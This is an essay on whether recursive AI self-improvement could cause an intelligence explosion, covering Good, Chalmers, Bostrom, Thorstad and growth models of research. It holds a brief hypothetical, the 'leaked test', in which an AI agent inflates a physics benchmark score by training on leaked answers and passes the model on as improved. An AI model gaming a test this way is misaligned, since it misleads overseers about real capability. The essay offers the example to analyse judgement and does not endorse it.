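# The intelligence explosion: whether machines that improve machines could cause one, and whether they would need human-like sensitivity to context

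## The two questions and the terms they use

An intelligence explosion is a series of machines, each designing a more capable successor, until they far exceed human ability. The statistician I. J. Good set out the idea in the 1960s, when the best programs could play draughts and prove elementary theorems, and for decades few academics took it up. By late 2026 the companies building the most capable AI systems were publishing figures on how much of their research those systems did. The first question is whether machines that improve machines could cause an intelligence explosion, or whether the gains would shrink with each round until the process stopped. The second is whether such machines would need the human ability to see what matters in a particular situation, which machines may lack.

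### Good's argument

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. By this Good meant a machine able to "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. He concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and that human intelligence would fall far behind.

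The argument depends on its middle step, that designing machines is an intellectual task. A machine that surpasses people at every intellectual task therefore also surpasses them at designing machines. A machine that far surpassed people only at chess would not start an intelligence explosion, because skill at chess does not help to make the next chess machine.

This argument has a small gap, because a machine that outdoes human designers may not be able to design something better than itself. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, closes the gap by noting that people designed the first such machine, so a better designer than people could improve on it. But "unquestionably" is still too strong. The economists Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that an explosion need not follow if each improvement is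 harder to find than the last, or if the process runs short of something that cleverness cannot replace, such as computing power.

Good also wrote that people would never have to invent anything else after the first ultraintelligent machine, as long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People often quote the line without this condition, but the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge included it in *Technological Singularity*.

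Good had sketched how the process might begin three years earlier, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a human baby would then cost many times more, and one with that of a baby Newton only a small percentage more again. People could educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good guessed that all this would happen by 1978, and in 1965 he still thought an ultraintelligent machine more likely than not within the twentieth century. Both forecasts were wrong, but the argument does not depend on them, because it concerns what would follow if such a machine existed, not when someone will build it.

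### A loop, an acceleration and an explosion

Writers often conflate three things. The first is recursive self-improvement, and they disagree about how broadly to define it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reserves the term in *When AI builds itself* (2026) for a system that can design and develop its own successor with no human help. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), applies it to any case in which AI contributes to the research that produces better AI, even if people still do almost all the work. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer, in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), describes a working group that met in October 2026 to list the conditions for going ahead with recursive self-improvement and soon found that its members had to agree on what the term meant.

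Ord's broad sense is more useful because it leaves open how much people still do and how far the process goes. It covers both a system that alters itself and one that builds a replacement. Good had earlier recognized that this difference might matter, because a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement but could still agree to grow larger. Recursive self-improvement in the broad sense is already under way, but that alone tells us little about where it leads.

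Self-sustaining acceleration is a stronger condition. Cunningham and colleagues define it as AI progress that keeps speeding up without growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or computing power. People may still be doing some of the work, as long as the acceleration does not come from adding more of them.

Some invented numbers show the difference between self-improvement, self-sustaining acceleration and an intelligence explosion. Suppose a laboratory freezes its staff and its stock of chips and lets its AI systems take on more of the research. On some agreed scale, the systems improve by 10 per cent in the first year, and the percentage gain halves each year after that. Each generation helps to build a better one, yet the systems never get more than about 21 per cent above their starting point. If the yearly gains are 10, 20 and 40 per cent instead, the acceleration is self-sustaining,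 because the laboratory has added no staff or chips. An intelligence explosion would also require the systems to leave human ability far behind, which they would not do if they hit a ceiling just above the best human researchers. Conversely, a laboratory that buys more chips every year might improve its machines at a steady rate until they are far more capable than people, with no self-sustaining acceleration.

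### Infinity, speed and intelligence

In a note to his 1962 essay, Good explains that "explosive" means far faster than has ever occurred before in any science. The term does not imply infinite growth, and Good allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought one was unlikely.

Some economists and mathematicians use the term differently. Cunningham and colleagues reserve "intelligence explosion" for the case in which AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time. This is usually called a finite-time singularity, meaning that a quantity in an equation passes every finite level before some fixed date. Chalmers quotes a 1996 illustration by Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a prominent writer on AI risk. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of designers' work, and that machines take over the designing. The first doubling takes two years. The designers now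 think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, then three months. If this continues without limit, the intervals add up to four years, and computing speed passes every finite level within that time.

Physical limits would stop any real quantity from reaching infinity, and Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects otherwise. The serious claim is that such a curve might fit a substantial part of the path. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind add in *From AGI to ASI* (2026) that frictions in finite systems typically bend the curve into an S long before the date when it would reach infinity. None of this counts against Good, because his explosion only has to go far beyond human ability before it flattens.

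The word "singularity" causes confusion for the same reason. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, uses it for infinite progress in finite time. Chalmers uses it for Good's process, whether or not anything becomes infinite, so an argument that refutes only infinite progress does not rule out a singularity in his sense.

Yudkowsky's illustration also concerns only speed. A machine that thinks exactly as well as a competent engineer, but a thousand times faster, reaches the same conclusions as the engineer, only sooner. Chalmers treats an explosion of speed and an explosion of intelligence as logically independent, though each would help bring about the other. Ord makes a similar distinction in discussing recent economic models, several of which track how much AI labour a given stock of chips can supply. In those models, AI labour is in effect a workforce that grows without limit while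 its ability stays fixed. Ord calls this an efficiency explosion, or a labour explosion, and takes it as a lower bound on what might happen, since the same workforce could also research how to make itself more intelligent.

### The leaked test

Whether more speed or more workers would be enough depends on what the work demands. For example, an AI agent (a system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools) might have to raise a language model's score on a test of a thousand physics questions. It can change the training data, retrain the model and check the new score. It tries several collections of web pages, and the score jumps from 60 to 85 per cent with one that happens to contain the test questions and their answers.

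The agent has done what it was told, but a good researcher sees at once that the gain is worthless. The score mattered only as a measure of how well the model would answer unseen physics questions, and it can't measure that if the model has memorised the answers. The instruction didn't mention this because nobody thought it needed to.

A rule against training on test answers would catch this leak, but it might well miss a translated copy of the test, or practice questions written by another model that had seen the answers. It would also forbid some harmless things, such as training on an old test that the laboratory no longer uses to measure anything. The researcher can handle these cases and others that nobody has listed. This ability to tell what matters in a particular situation, and to act on it, without a complete list of rules is called sensitivity to context.

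In a chain of machines designing machines, if the agent keeps the leaked data and passes the model on as an improvement, the next round starts from a system that has higher recorded scores but is no better at physics. With faster chips, the agent would only make the same mistake sooner.

Judgement means deciding well when no rule or automatic test settles the answer, including asking whether the question is framed correctly. Research taste is judgement applied to choosing research problems, choosing experiments and interpreting ambiguous results. Anthropic lists "which results to trust" among the decisions in which people still have the advantage, and the leaked test called for that kind of decision.

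"Human-like" is more ambiguous, since it can mean doing a task as well as people do or doing it well in the same way they do. An agent might catch every leak by comparing the training data with the test line by line, in forty languages. It would then do as well as the researcher, but by a very different method.

### The sceptical argument

With these terms in hand, the case against an explosion runs as follows.

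1. An intelligence explosion needs machines that can keep designing better machines without people.
2. That work needs human-like sensitivity to context.
3. Machines lack this sensitivity, or people cannot build it because they do not understand human judgement.
4. So there will be no intelligence explosion.

The first two steps together make up the requirement claim, which is that an intelligence explosion needs machines with human-like sensitivity to context. No single author seems to have made the whole argument in this form. Different authors have stated different parts of it, and some do not believe the part they state.

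Anthropic's narrow definition of recursive self-improvement comes close to the first step, since it requires a machine that needs no people. Anthropic also states the second step as an objection to its own evidence, which it then answers. The objection is that without the judgement to choose problems, Claude would be a capable assistant but could not drive AI progress alone. Cunningham and colleagues mention "lack of taste" only as one possible reason why a shortage of human labour might hold research back. An editor of the volume containing Good's 1962 essay added a similar point at the end of the essay, that in some very difficult fields human scientists might keep an advantage because they draw clues from experiences that nobody can translate into machine language.

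The third step has the firmest defenders. In a 2007 essay on why AI inspired by Heidegger's philosophy had failed, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that people pick out what is relevant through their needs, their bodies and their culture. He argued that a machine would need a detailed model of all these before it could learn to act intelligently in the human world, and he thought that building one had no chance of success. Erik Larson, in the 2021 book *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence*, holds that people make conjectures informed by context and experience and that nobody has any idea how to program this. Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and the philosopher Barry Smith argue in their book that human intelligence is a complex system and that the mathematics for modelling such systems does not exist, according to the summary in *Considering Counterarguments on the Singularity*.

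Other writers deny the singularity on different grounds. Braga and Logan (2017), in *The Emperor of Strong AI Has No Clothes*, argue that machines lack a whole range of properties that living organisms have, so context is at most part of their case. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) makes the same form of argument, but the missing ability is learning continually from new experience without losing old knowledge.

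The sceptic disputes whether anyone can build an ultraintelligent machine, and whether a lesser one could start an intelligence explosion, more than Good's inference. Judging whether a result means anything is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine would by definition be better at it than people. Good granted that designing one would take a better understanding of "the human brain or human thought or both". But he had suggested, in a note to the 1962 essay, that we tend to speak of a machine's "judgement" exactly when its designers do not fully understand the logic of its decision, and that machines trained by reinforcement (reward for success) were liable to make such judgements. If so, people might build a machine that has judgement without first understanding how judgement works.

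The argument has two weaknesses, apart from any doubts about its premises. First, it works only if "human-like" means the same thing in the second step as in the third. Dreyfus's reasons concern the way people are sensitive to context, but research would seem to require only that a machine be as good at it as people are. Proving that machines are not sensitive to context in the way people are would not prove that they are worse at it. Second, Larson says that nobody can engineer the necessary inferences "with our current knowledge of AI", which supports the conclusion that an explosion will not happen yet, but not that it will never happen.

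AI already does part of the work of AI research, but people at Anthropic and OpenAI still decide which problems to pursue and which results to believe. Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August agents in the company's research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. This figure measures running time, not research output, although Kahn (2026) reported it as output in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*.

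## The argument for an explosion, premise by premise

Good went from an ultraintelligent machine to an intelligence explosion in a single sentence. In 2010 Chalmers broke that step into separate premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false:

1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average person (before long, absent defeaters).
2. If there is, there will be AI more intelligent than any person (soon after, absent defeaters).
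3. If there is AI more intelligent than any person, there will be AI far more intelligent than any person (soon after, absent defeaters).
4. So there will be AI far more intelligent than any person (before too long, absent defeaters).

Chalmers calls the premises equivalence, extension and amplification, and the end point superintelligence. A superintelligent machine would be at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. In the argument, "before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Chalmers thought human-level AI was more likely than not by 2100, but would have been surprised to see it before 2040.

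To support the equivalence premise, Chalmers argues that engineers will eventually be able to simulate a brain, and that because evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, designers should be able to match it. Intelligence here refers only to behavior, so a machine that behaves intelligently counts as intelligent whether or not it is conscious.

### What counts as a defeater

A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Examples include a nuclear war, a ban on the research, and a machine that could build a better successor but is not motivated to.

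Chalmers counts something as a defeater only if it stops a machine from using its capacity to build a more intelligent one. If anything that prevented superintelligence counted, the argument would conclude only that superintelligence will arrive unless something prevents it. Suppose a machine more intelligent than any person tries hard to build a better one, has everything it needs, and fails because it is not clever enough. Nothing has stopped it from using its capacity, so there is no defeater, and the argument is wrong.

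Shortages are harder to classify. If a laboratory has too few chips to train its next model, we could say it lacks the capacity, or that it has the capacity but cannot use it. Chalmers notices this ambiguity and thinks it will not matter much. It matters more now, because economists think the process might run short of computing power, among other inputs. Someone who counts a shortage of chips as a defeater can accept every premise and still expect no explosion.

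### Methods that people can extend

The extension premise depends on the method that produces human-level AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. If an extendible method produces human-level AI, people will soon extend it and produce AI beyond the human level. Most of this follows from the definition, so the open question is whether the method will be extendible.

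Improving a method of creating intelligence does not always produce greater intelligence. Human reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but parents cannot have cleverer children by getting better at reproducing. Brain emulation, simulating a brain closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, has a similar limit. A better emulation is a more faithful copy, and a perfect copy of an ordinary brain has ordinary intelligence. Emulation might still help indirectly, since emulated researchers could run on faster hardware or in large groups and look for another method.

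Machine learning is different, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer. Chalmers expected human-level AI to come from a method of this kind, or from one that soon led to such a method.

The AI researcher Drew McDermott doubted this. Uziel Awret's *Introduction* (2012) to a journal symposium on Chalmers's paper reports McDermott's view that hardware advances come in unpredictable jumps, so nobody can count on the next one. McDermott also argued that no method can be extended indefinitely. In a 2012 reply to the symposium, Chalmers answered that the extension premise needs only a small, finite improvement, enough to pass the human level.

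That answer is mostly right, but the improvement is larger than it looks. Chalmers defines human-level AI by the average person and the next stage by the most intelligent person who has ever lived. A method that people can easily improve a little might stall somewhere between the two. A stall there seems unlikely, since it would be odd for machine intelligence to happen to stop within the human range, but the definition of an extendible method doesn't rule it out.

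### The induction

Chalmers supports the amplification premise with a mathematical induction, which proves a claim for a whole series by showing that each member leads to the next. AI₁ is the first machine more intelligent than any person, and AI₀ is its designer, which may be a group of people. The difference in intelligence between them is δ (delta). Each machine then builds the next, which is more intelligent than its builder by at least δ.

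1. If there is AI more intelligent than any person, there is an AI₁.
2. For every n above zero, if there is an AIₙ, then absent defeaters there will be an AIₙ₊₁.
3. If there is an AIₙ for every n, there will be superintelligence.
4. So if there is AI more intelligent than any person, then absent defeaters there will be superintelligence.

The difficult part is the claim that every machine in the series will have a successor. In Chalmers's argument, AI₁ is more intelligent than AI₀ by δ. If the extra intelligence brings a matching increase in design ability, AI₁ can build something at least δ better than anything AI₀ could build. AI₀ built AI₁, so the new machine exceeds AI₁ by at least δ and counts as AI₂. The same reasoning applies to AI₂, and so on.

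That reasoning assumes the proportionality thesis, which holds that whenever intelligence rises, the ability to design intelligent machines rises at least in proportion. Chalmers calls it the most crucial assumption in the argument.

A parody shows why Good's reasoning needs it. At a discussion in Berkeley, a teacher in the audience pointed out to Chalmers that a similar argument seems to work for teaching. A superteacher is someone we have taught to teach better than any existing teacher. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and there would be a teaching explosion.

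Few people expect teaching to cause an intelligence explosion. Chalmers suggests that proportionality probably fails for teaching, because a teacher who is 10 per cent better does not necessarily produce pupils who are 10 per cent better, and the pupils' brains set a limit. Machine design may escape this limit, because a designer can change the part of a machine that corresponds to the brain. We need facts about machines to establish this, because the argument has the same form for teaching and for machine design.

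### Gains that shrink

Chalmers describes how the proportionality thesis might fail. A 10 per cent increase in intelligence might yield only a 5 per cent increase in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. The gains in the laboratory with a frozen staff followed the same pattern. Each machine would be more intelligent than the last, but the total gain over the original designers would never exceed about 21 per cent.

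McDermott objected to the induction on the grounds that a series of ever smaller increases can approach a limit. Chalmers replied that the definition of the series rules this out, since every step must be at least δ. He is right, but the definition doesn't guarantee that real gains will be that large. If they shrink towards zero, then at some point there is no AIₙ₊₁, and the claim that every machine has a successor is false.

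However, shrinking gains do not always lead to a limit. The table compares a constant gain of 10 per cent with Chalmers's halving gains and with an invented case in which the gains fall more slowly, each being 10 per cent divided by the generation number (10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 and so on). The designers start at 100.

| Generations | Constant gain | Gain halves each time | Gain falls slowly |
|---|---|---|---|
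| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 5 | 161 | 121 | 125 |
| 10 | 259 | 121 | 133 |
| 49 | 10,672 | 121 | 155 |

In the last column, intelligence has no ceiling but takes more than 600 generations to double. A series can therefore grow without limit and still never produce an intelligence explosion in practice. According to Ord, a model that proceeds by generations has a finite-time singularity exactly when the gains add up without bound and the times between generations add up to a finite total. Chalmers's argument requires much less, because reaching superintelligence takes only a finite gain in intelligence.

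For the same reason, the proportionality thesis need not hold forever. Chalmers allows it to hold for only a certain class of systems and a limited number of generations. If superintelligence means 100 times human intelligence, a gain of 10 per cent per generation would reach it in 49 generations.

Proportionality also doesn't determine how long each generation takes. At one generation a year, those 49 generations would take about half a century, which is within Chalmers's "decades" but is hardly an explosion. To get a faster one, Chalmers separately assumes that the machines designing their successors will run on much faster hardware than the brain.

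### The choice of scale

These percentages only make sense on some scale of intelligence, and changing the scale can change the result. Suppose four successive machines score 16, 32, 64 and 128 on a test. Each score is double the last, so the gains look proportionate. If we report the base-2 logarithms instead, the scores become 4, 5, 6 and 7. The gains between the same machines are now 25, 20 and about 17 per cent, so they seem to be shrinking.

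Changing the scale can also make limited gains look unlimited. Chalmers's halving gains approach a ceiling of about 121.4, but on a scale that stretches enough near that point, the same machines would appear to improve without limit, even though they hardly differed from one another.

Chalmers accepts that if the argument works on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on another. His 2010 paper therefore allows only measures that fit our ordinary idea of intelligence well enough for the conclusion to mean what it seems to mean. For example, if superintelligence is defined as 100 times human intelligence, a machine with that score must be far more intelligent than us in the ordinary sense.

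The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that any measure people devise will be distorted by their human point of view. Chalmers answered that such a measure would at least capture something people care about. That is a good reason to think the conclusion would matter if true, but it does not tell us how to check whether one machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than another, and without that we cannot test the proportionality thesis directly. Hutter, who agrees with nearly all of Chalmers's analysis, remarks in *Can Intelligence Explode?* that the analysis avoids the question of what intelligence is.

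### The evidence for proportionality

Chalmers gives little evidence for the proportionality thesis. His main example is Alan Turing, a founder of computer science. Chalmers suggests that a relatively small advantage in design ability let Turing design a computer, while an average person could design nothing of importance. On this view, a 10 per cent increase in the relevant abilities might well lead to a further increase of more than 10 per cent.

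The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that this evidence is local, while the thesis has to hold over a long process of self-improvement. One example of a steep curve doesn't show that the curve stays steep. The example also comes from the earliest years of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so a sceptic can accept that returns were high then and still expect them to fall.

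Thorstad also says Chalmers confuses intelligence with the ability to design. Thorstad argues that Turing had many contemporaries who surpassed him in intelligence but were far worse at designing intelligent machines. Restating the example purely in terms of design ability doesn't help, because it isn't obvious that Turing's machines could design anything, or that the gap between Turing and an average person was small.

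Both objections succeed against the Turing example, but neither shows that the proportionality thesis is false. Thorstad has separate reasons to expect slower growth, but here he relies on the burden of proof, since a claim this extraordinary needs strong evidence.

One reader, commenting on Riley Harris's summary of the paper, asked what evidence could meet that standard before an explosion began. The same reader argued that humans must be close to the least intelligent beings that could design something more intelligent than themselves. If so, intelligence could rise far above the human level, but the rise could be very slow, so this argument supports the extension premise more than it supports proportionality.

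Chalmers's 2012 reply came too early to answer Thorstad and does not supply the missing evidence. Chalmers admits he has no knockdown argument and says that the prospects for a full singularity may depend largely on the proportionality thesis. He was also disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries focused on that thesis, although Awret reports that one contributor, the AI researcher Igor Aleksander, thought more intelligence might bring diminishing returns in design.

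As a fallback, the reply argues that even if machines could not become much more intelligent than people, they could become much faster and more numerous. Chalmers imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. Five years is about 160 million seconds, so this assumes an enormous increase in speed. The project also had to enrich uranium, and faster thinking alone would not have done that in a second.

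Running more copies of an AI raises a different problem. In *Rebooting the Singularity*, Tom Davidson, of the research group Forethought, and a co-author defend the possibility of rapid progress. When the co-author announced the paper online, a reader objected that copies of one AI researcher are unlike a team of different people because they all share the same blind spots. The co-author replied that copies of an excellent researcher could retrain and develop new ideas, whereas a company that keeps hiring has to settle for weaker candidates. This is a reasonable answer for work that divides into separate tasks, but if one copy would accept the result of the leaked physics test, the others might well accept it too.

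More recent defenders tend to argue for a weaker claim instead of proving that proportionality holds over a long range. Davidson and a co-author distinguish a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one, and argue that the weak version has much better support and is nearly as worrying for safety. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly concludes that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but that recursive self-improvement could credibly change what AI systems can do within a short time, in ways that matter for safety.

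This is a sensible response to Thorstad, because a shorter climb needs evidence over a shorter range. But it also concedes that the gain may be limited, since ten generations of improvement at a constant 10 per cent produce a machine about 2.6 times as intelligent as its original designers. Such a machine might be dangerous, but whether it would leave human ability far behind, as Good's explosion requires, again depends on the scale.

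### Bostrom's version

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument another form in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to Thorstad, Bostrom treats the speed of improvement as a fraction:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the design effort going into the system, adjusted for quality. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort it takes to gain one more unit of intelligence. The formula separates how much more work a better machine can do from how much harder the work has become, while the proportionality thesis combines them.

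If optimisation power rises in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, though perhaps slowly. Bostrom gets a finite-time singularity by assuming instead that recalcitrance equals one divided by intelligence. A machine that is twice as intelligent then does twice the work on a problem that is half as hard, so it improves four times as fast. In this model, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level within 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months.

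To argue that recalcitrance falls, Bostrom supposes that a roughly constant design effort had been doubling the capacity of computer systems every 18 months, broadly in line with the historical trend. Thorstad replies that the effort was not constant, since economists estimate that each doubling of hardware capacity required about 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. Thorstad also denies that machines became twice as intelligent whenever their hardware capacity doubled.

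This seems right about chips, and it removes Bostrom's historical support for falling recalcitrance. Bostrom also suggests other ways a system could make easy gains, such as training on a much larger library. Thorstad finds several of these plausible, but sees no sign that the gains would continue long enough to cause an explosion.

### Three kinds of obstacle

Chalmers sorts the possible obstacles to an explosion into three kinds. One kind, structural obstacles, would keep gains in the ability to design machines from leading to further gains. Intelligence might have a ceiling near the human level, people might be unable to build anything more intelligent than themselves, or returns might diminish, which Chalmers considers the most serious of these. Designers who make only small changes might also reach a machine that every small change makes worse. Chalmers replies that there are many possible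 changes to try, and that a designer who sees a promising but very different design can build it directly.

Correlation obstacles arise if one ability grows without improving other important abilities. For example, machines might become far better at programming but no better at solving scientific or social problems. Chalmers suspects that this would limit an explosion less than it seems, because machines that excel at programming might be able to build other machines with the missing abilities.

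Manifestation obstacles are the defeaters, which keep machines from being improved even though they could be. They include wars, shortages of energy or money, and decisions by people, governments or the machines themselves. Chalmers thinks these are the most serious obstacles, and that a lack of motivation is the most likely of them. But when he discussed the subject at the West Point military academy, the consensus was that the US government would not block the research, because a foreign power might then develop the machines first.

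The sceptical argument about sensitivity to context could fall under either of the first two headings. If machines lack this sensitivity and cannot design better machines without it, the obstacle is structural and the process stops. If they need it only for other kinds of work, the obstacle is one of correlation, and machines could far surpass us at programming or chip design but remain poor at tasks that depend on recognising what matters in a situation.

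### What recent progress changes

AI progress in 2025 and 2026 has made the equivalence premise much easier to accept. In 2010 Chalmers wrote that the main bottleneck was finding the right algorithms, and that nobody had come close. AI systems now do better than an average person at a wide range of intellectual work, including most programming. Whether they are already at least as intelligent as an average person overall depends on how much weight we give to what they still do badly.

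The extension premise is also easier to accept, because these systems come from machine learning, the kind of method that Chalmers expected people to be able to extend. Developers have extended it repeatedly without hitting a ceiling at the level of the average person, though they have spent far more on chips and data to do so.

The amplification premise has gained less support. Thorstad objected to the Turing example partly because Turing's machines had no obvious ability to design anything. That is no longer true of the best AI systems, which already write most of Anthropic's code. So researchers can now, in principle, measure how much a better system contributes to the next one. But according to Der Spiegel (2026), Anthropic wrote in 2026 that recursive self-improvement, in the company's own narrow sense, had not yet arrived, though it "could arrive before most institutions are prepared".

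The proportionality thesis has barely been tested. With each generation of models, companies have added staff, chips and data as well as better AI assistance, so we cannot tell from rapid progress how much of the gain came from the AI. A fairer test would hold the other inputs fixed for several generations and check whether each improvement in the AI's design ability led to at least as large an improvement in the next system.

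## When self-improvement speeds up and when it fizzles out

If a laboratory kept its staff and number of chips fixed, further progress would depend on how much each improvement in its AI helped to produce the next. A few equations show how much each improvement must help for progress to speed up, and how far apart two laboratories can end up after starting at almost the same pace.

### The growth equation

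Let A stand for how good an AI system is on some scale, and let Ȧ ("A-dot") stand for the rate at which A is rising. The simplest equation for self-improvement is

Ȧ = k × A^r

where A^r means A raised to the power r. The constant k sets the overall pace. The exponent r fixes how much faster a better system improves, because when A doubles, the rate of improvement rises by a factor of 2^r. With r = 1, a system that is twice as good improves twice as fast. With r = 2, it improves four times as fast.

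Each doubling also requires twice the gain of the one before. Rising from 1 to 2 takes a gain of 1, and rising from 2 to 4 takes a gain of 2. Each doubling therefore takes 2 ÷ 2^r = 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before.

If r is below 1, each doubling of A takes longer than the last. Growth never stops, but its percentage rate falls towards zero, which Cunningham and colleagues call fizzling out. If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time and growth is exponential, like money earning a fixed rate of interest. If r is above 1, each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the last one took, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period, which is called a finite-time singularity.

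At r = 0, growth is linear. Benthall's *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2015) used this case against Bostrom, who had supposed that recalcitrance (the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence) might fall as machines improve. Benthall supposed that it might instead rise in proportion to intelligence. A machine twice as intelligent would then put twice the effort into a problem twice as hard, and would improve no faster than before.

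### Deriving r from a model of research

To find out what r might be, Ord and several others start from a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

Ȧ = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here L is the number of researchers and δ (delta) is a constant for their productivity.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress. If λ is 1, doubling the staff doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 0.7, doubling the staff multiplies the rate by only 1.62, because some of the newcomers duplicate others' work.

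The exponent β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find. With a fixed staff, each doubling of A divides the percentage growth rate by 2^β. A β of 0.4 cuts the growth rate by about 24 per cent per doubling, and a β of 0.9 by about 46 per cent.

In this model a fixed human staff makes smaller and smaller percentage gains, and steady growth requires a growing number of researchers. Better technology does not produce more researchers by itself. That changes once AI does the research, because the number of AI researchers depends on how many copies the chips can run:

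L = C × A

C is the amount of computing power, and A is now the amount of research labour that each unit of it supplies. If engineers make the AI twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

Ȧ = δ × (C × A)^λ × A^(1−β) = (δ × C^λ) × A^(1+λ−β)

With the stock of chips fixed, the part in the last pair of brackets to contain C is a constant, so it plays the role of k. The rest has the form of the growth equation, with

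r = 1 + λ − β

Progress therefore speeds up if λ is greater than β, that is, if doubling the workforce speeds up research more than the increasing difficulty of the problems slows it down. The derivation assumes that AI does all the research, and even then β can exceed λ. This is why Cunningham and colleagues reject the common assumption that progress must accelerate once AI research is fully automated.

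### Two worked cases

The following parameters are only illustrative. Let k be 1 per year and let A start at 1.

Suppose λ is 0.7 and β is 0.4, so r is 1.3. When A doubles, the larger workforce multiplies the growth rate by 1.62, and the harder problems multiply it by 0.76. The growth rate therefore rises by about 23 per cent, and each doubling takes about 0.81 times as long as the last. The first takes 0.63 years, the next 0.51, then 0.41, and so on. These times add up to about 3.3 years, at which point the curve turns vertical.

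If the difficulty of finding ideas rises faster, with β at 0.9, then r is 0.8. The larger workforce still multiplies the growth rate by 1.62, but the harder problems multiply it by 0.54. The growth rate falls by about 13 per cent, so each doubling takes about 1.15 times as long as the last.

| | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A after 1 year | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| A after 2 years | 5.4 | 7.4 | 21 |
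| A after 3 years | 10.5 | 20 | 2,154 |
| Years to reach 1,024 (ten doublings) | 15 | 6.9 | 2.9 |
| Years to reach infinity | never | never | 3.3 |

After one year the three systems are close together, and our measurements of AI are so rough that it would be hard to tell which curve each was on. Two years later, one is about 200 times better than another. Improvement can also be large even when it fizzles out, since the system with r = 0.8 still improves a thousandfold in 15 years.

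Many authors use r for a different quantity, the ratio λ ÷ β. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, describe it as the number of times the software doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. In the two cases above, the ratio is 1.75 and 0.78. It is above 1 exactly when Ord's r is above 1, so either quantity can be used to tell whether progress speeds up, but published values of one can't be substituted for the other.

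Davidson and Houlden also account for the chips that AI researchers need to run experiments, which Jones's equation leaves out. Better software does not add to the stock of chips, so even an unlimited supply of automated researchers could be held up waiting to use them. Their model gives research labour a weight, α, between 0 and 1, and each doubling then takes 2^(β−λα) times as long as the last. If only labour matters, α is 1 and the formula gives the same 0.81 and 1.15 as before. If labour and experiments matter equally, α is 0.5. With λ at 0.7 and β at 0.4, each doubling then takes about 4 per cent longer than the last, so the previously explosive case fizzles out.

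### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

In the equation Ȧ = k × A^r, any growth that is faster than exponential ends in a singularity. Ord showed in August 2026 that this is a peculiarity of the equation. A different one behaves differently:

Ȧ = A × log A

The percentage growth rate is now log A, the natural logarithm of A, which is roughly proportional to the number of digits in A. This rate rises without limit as A grows, so A eventually overtakes every exponential. If A starts at 2, it reaches about 6.6 after one year, 168 after two, 1.1 million after three and 27 quadrillion after four.

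Yet A is finite on every date. Its first doubling takes 0.69 years, and the next three take 0.41, 0.29 and 0.22. These times shrink faster at first than those in the r = 1.3 case, but the shrinking later slows, and the nth doubling takes about 1/n years. The sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + ... grows without limit, so infinitely many doublings would take infinitely long.

Ord suggests that one way this equation could arise is if A is the number of AI researchers and they learn a little from one another, so that each might contribute in proportion to the logarithm of their number. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had earlier preferred the same equation because it avoids infinity. But it describes a narrow case, because growth would be slower if researchers duplicated a modest amount of work or if ideas became modestly harder to find.

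Ord's more important result concerns how long each round of self-improvement takes. The equations so far are continuous, which means that each improvement speeds up research immediately. In practice, a laboratory has to design, train and deploy a new system before that system can help develop the next one. Ord calls this delay the generation time.

Suppose that r is 2, k is 1 and A starts at 1. In the continuous equation, A becomes infinite after exactly one year. If the laboratory instead benefits from its gains only once a year, when a new model is ready, A goes from 1 to 2, then to 6, 42 and 1,806, and passes three million in the fifth year, but it never becomes infinite.

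The same would be true if each round took a month or a second. As long as rounds have some minimum length, only a finite number of them fit before any given date, and each adds a finite amount. For a singularity, the time per round must shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite period.

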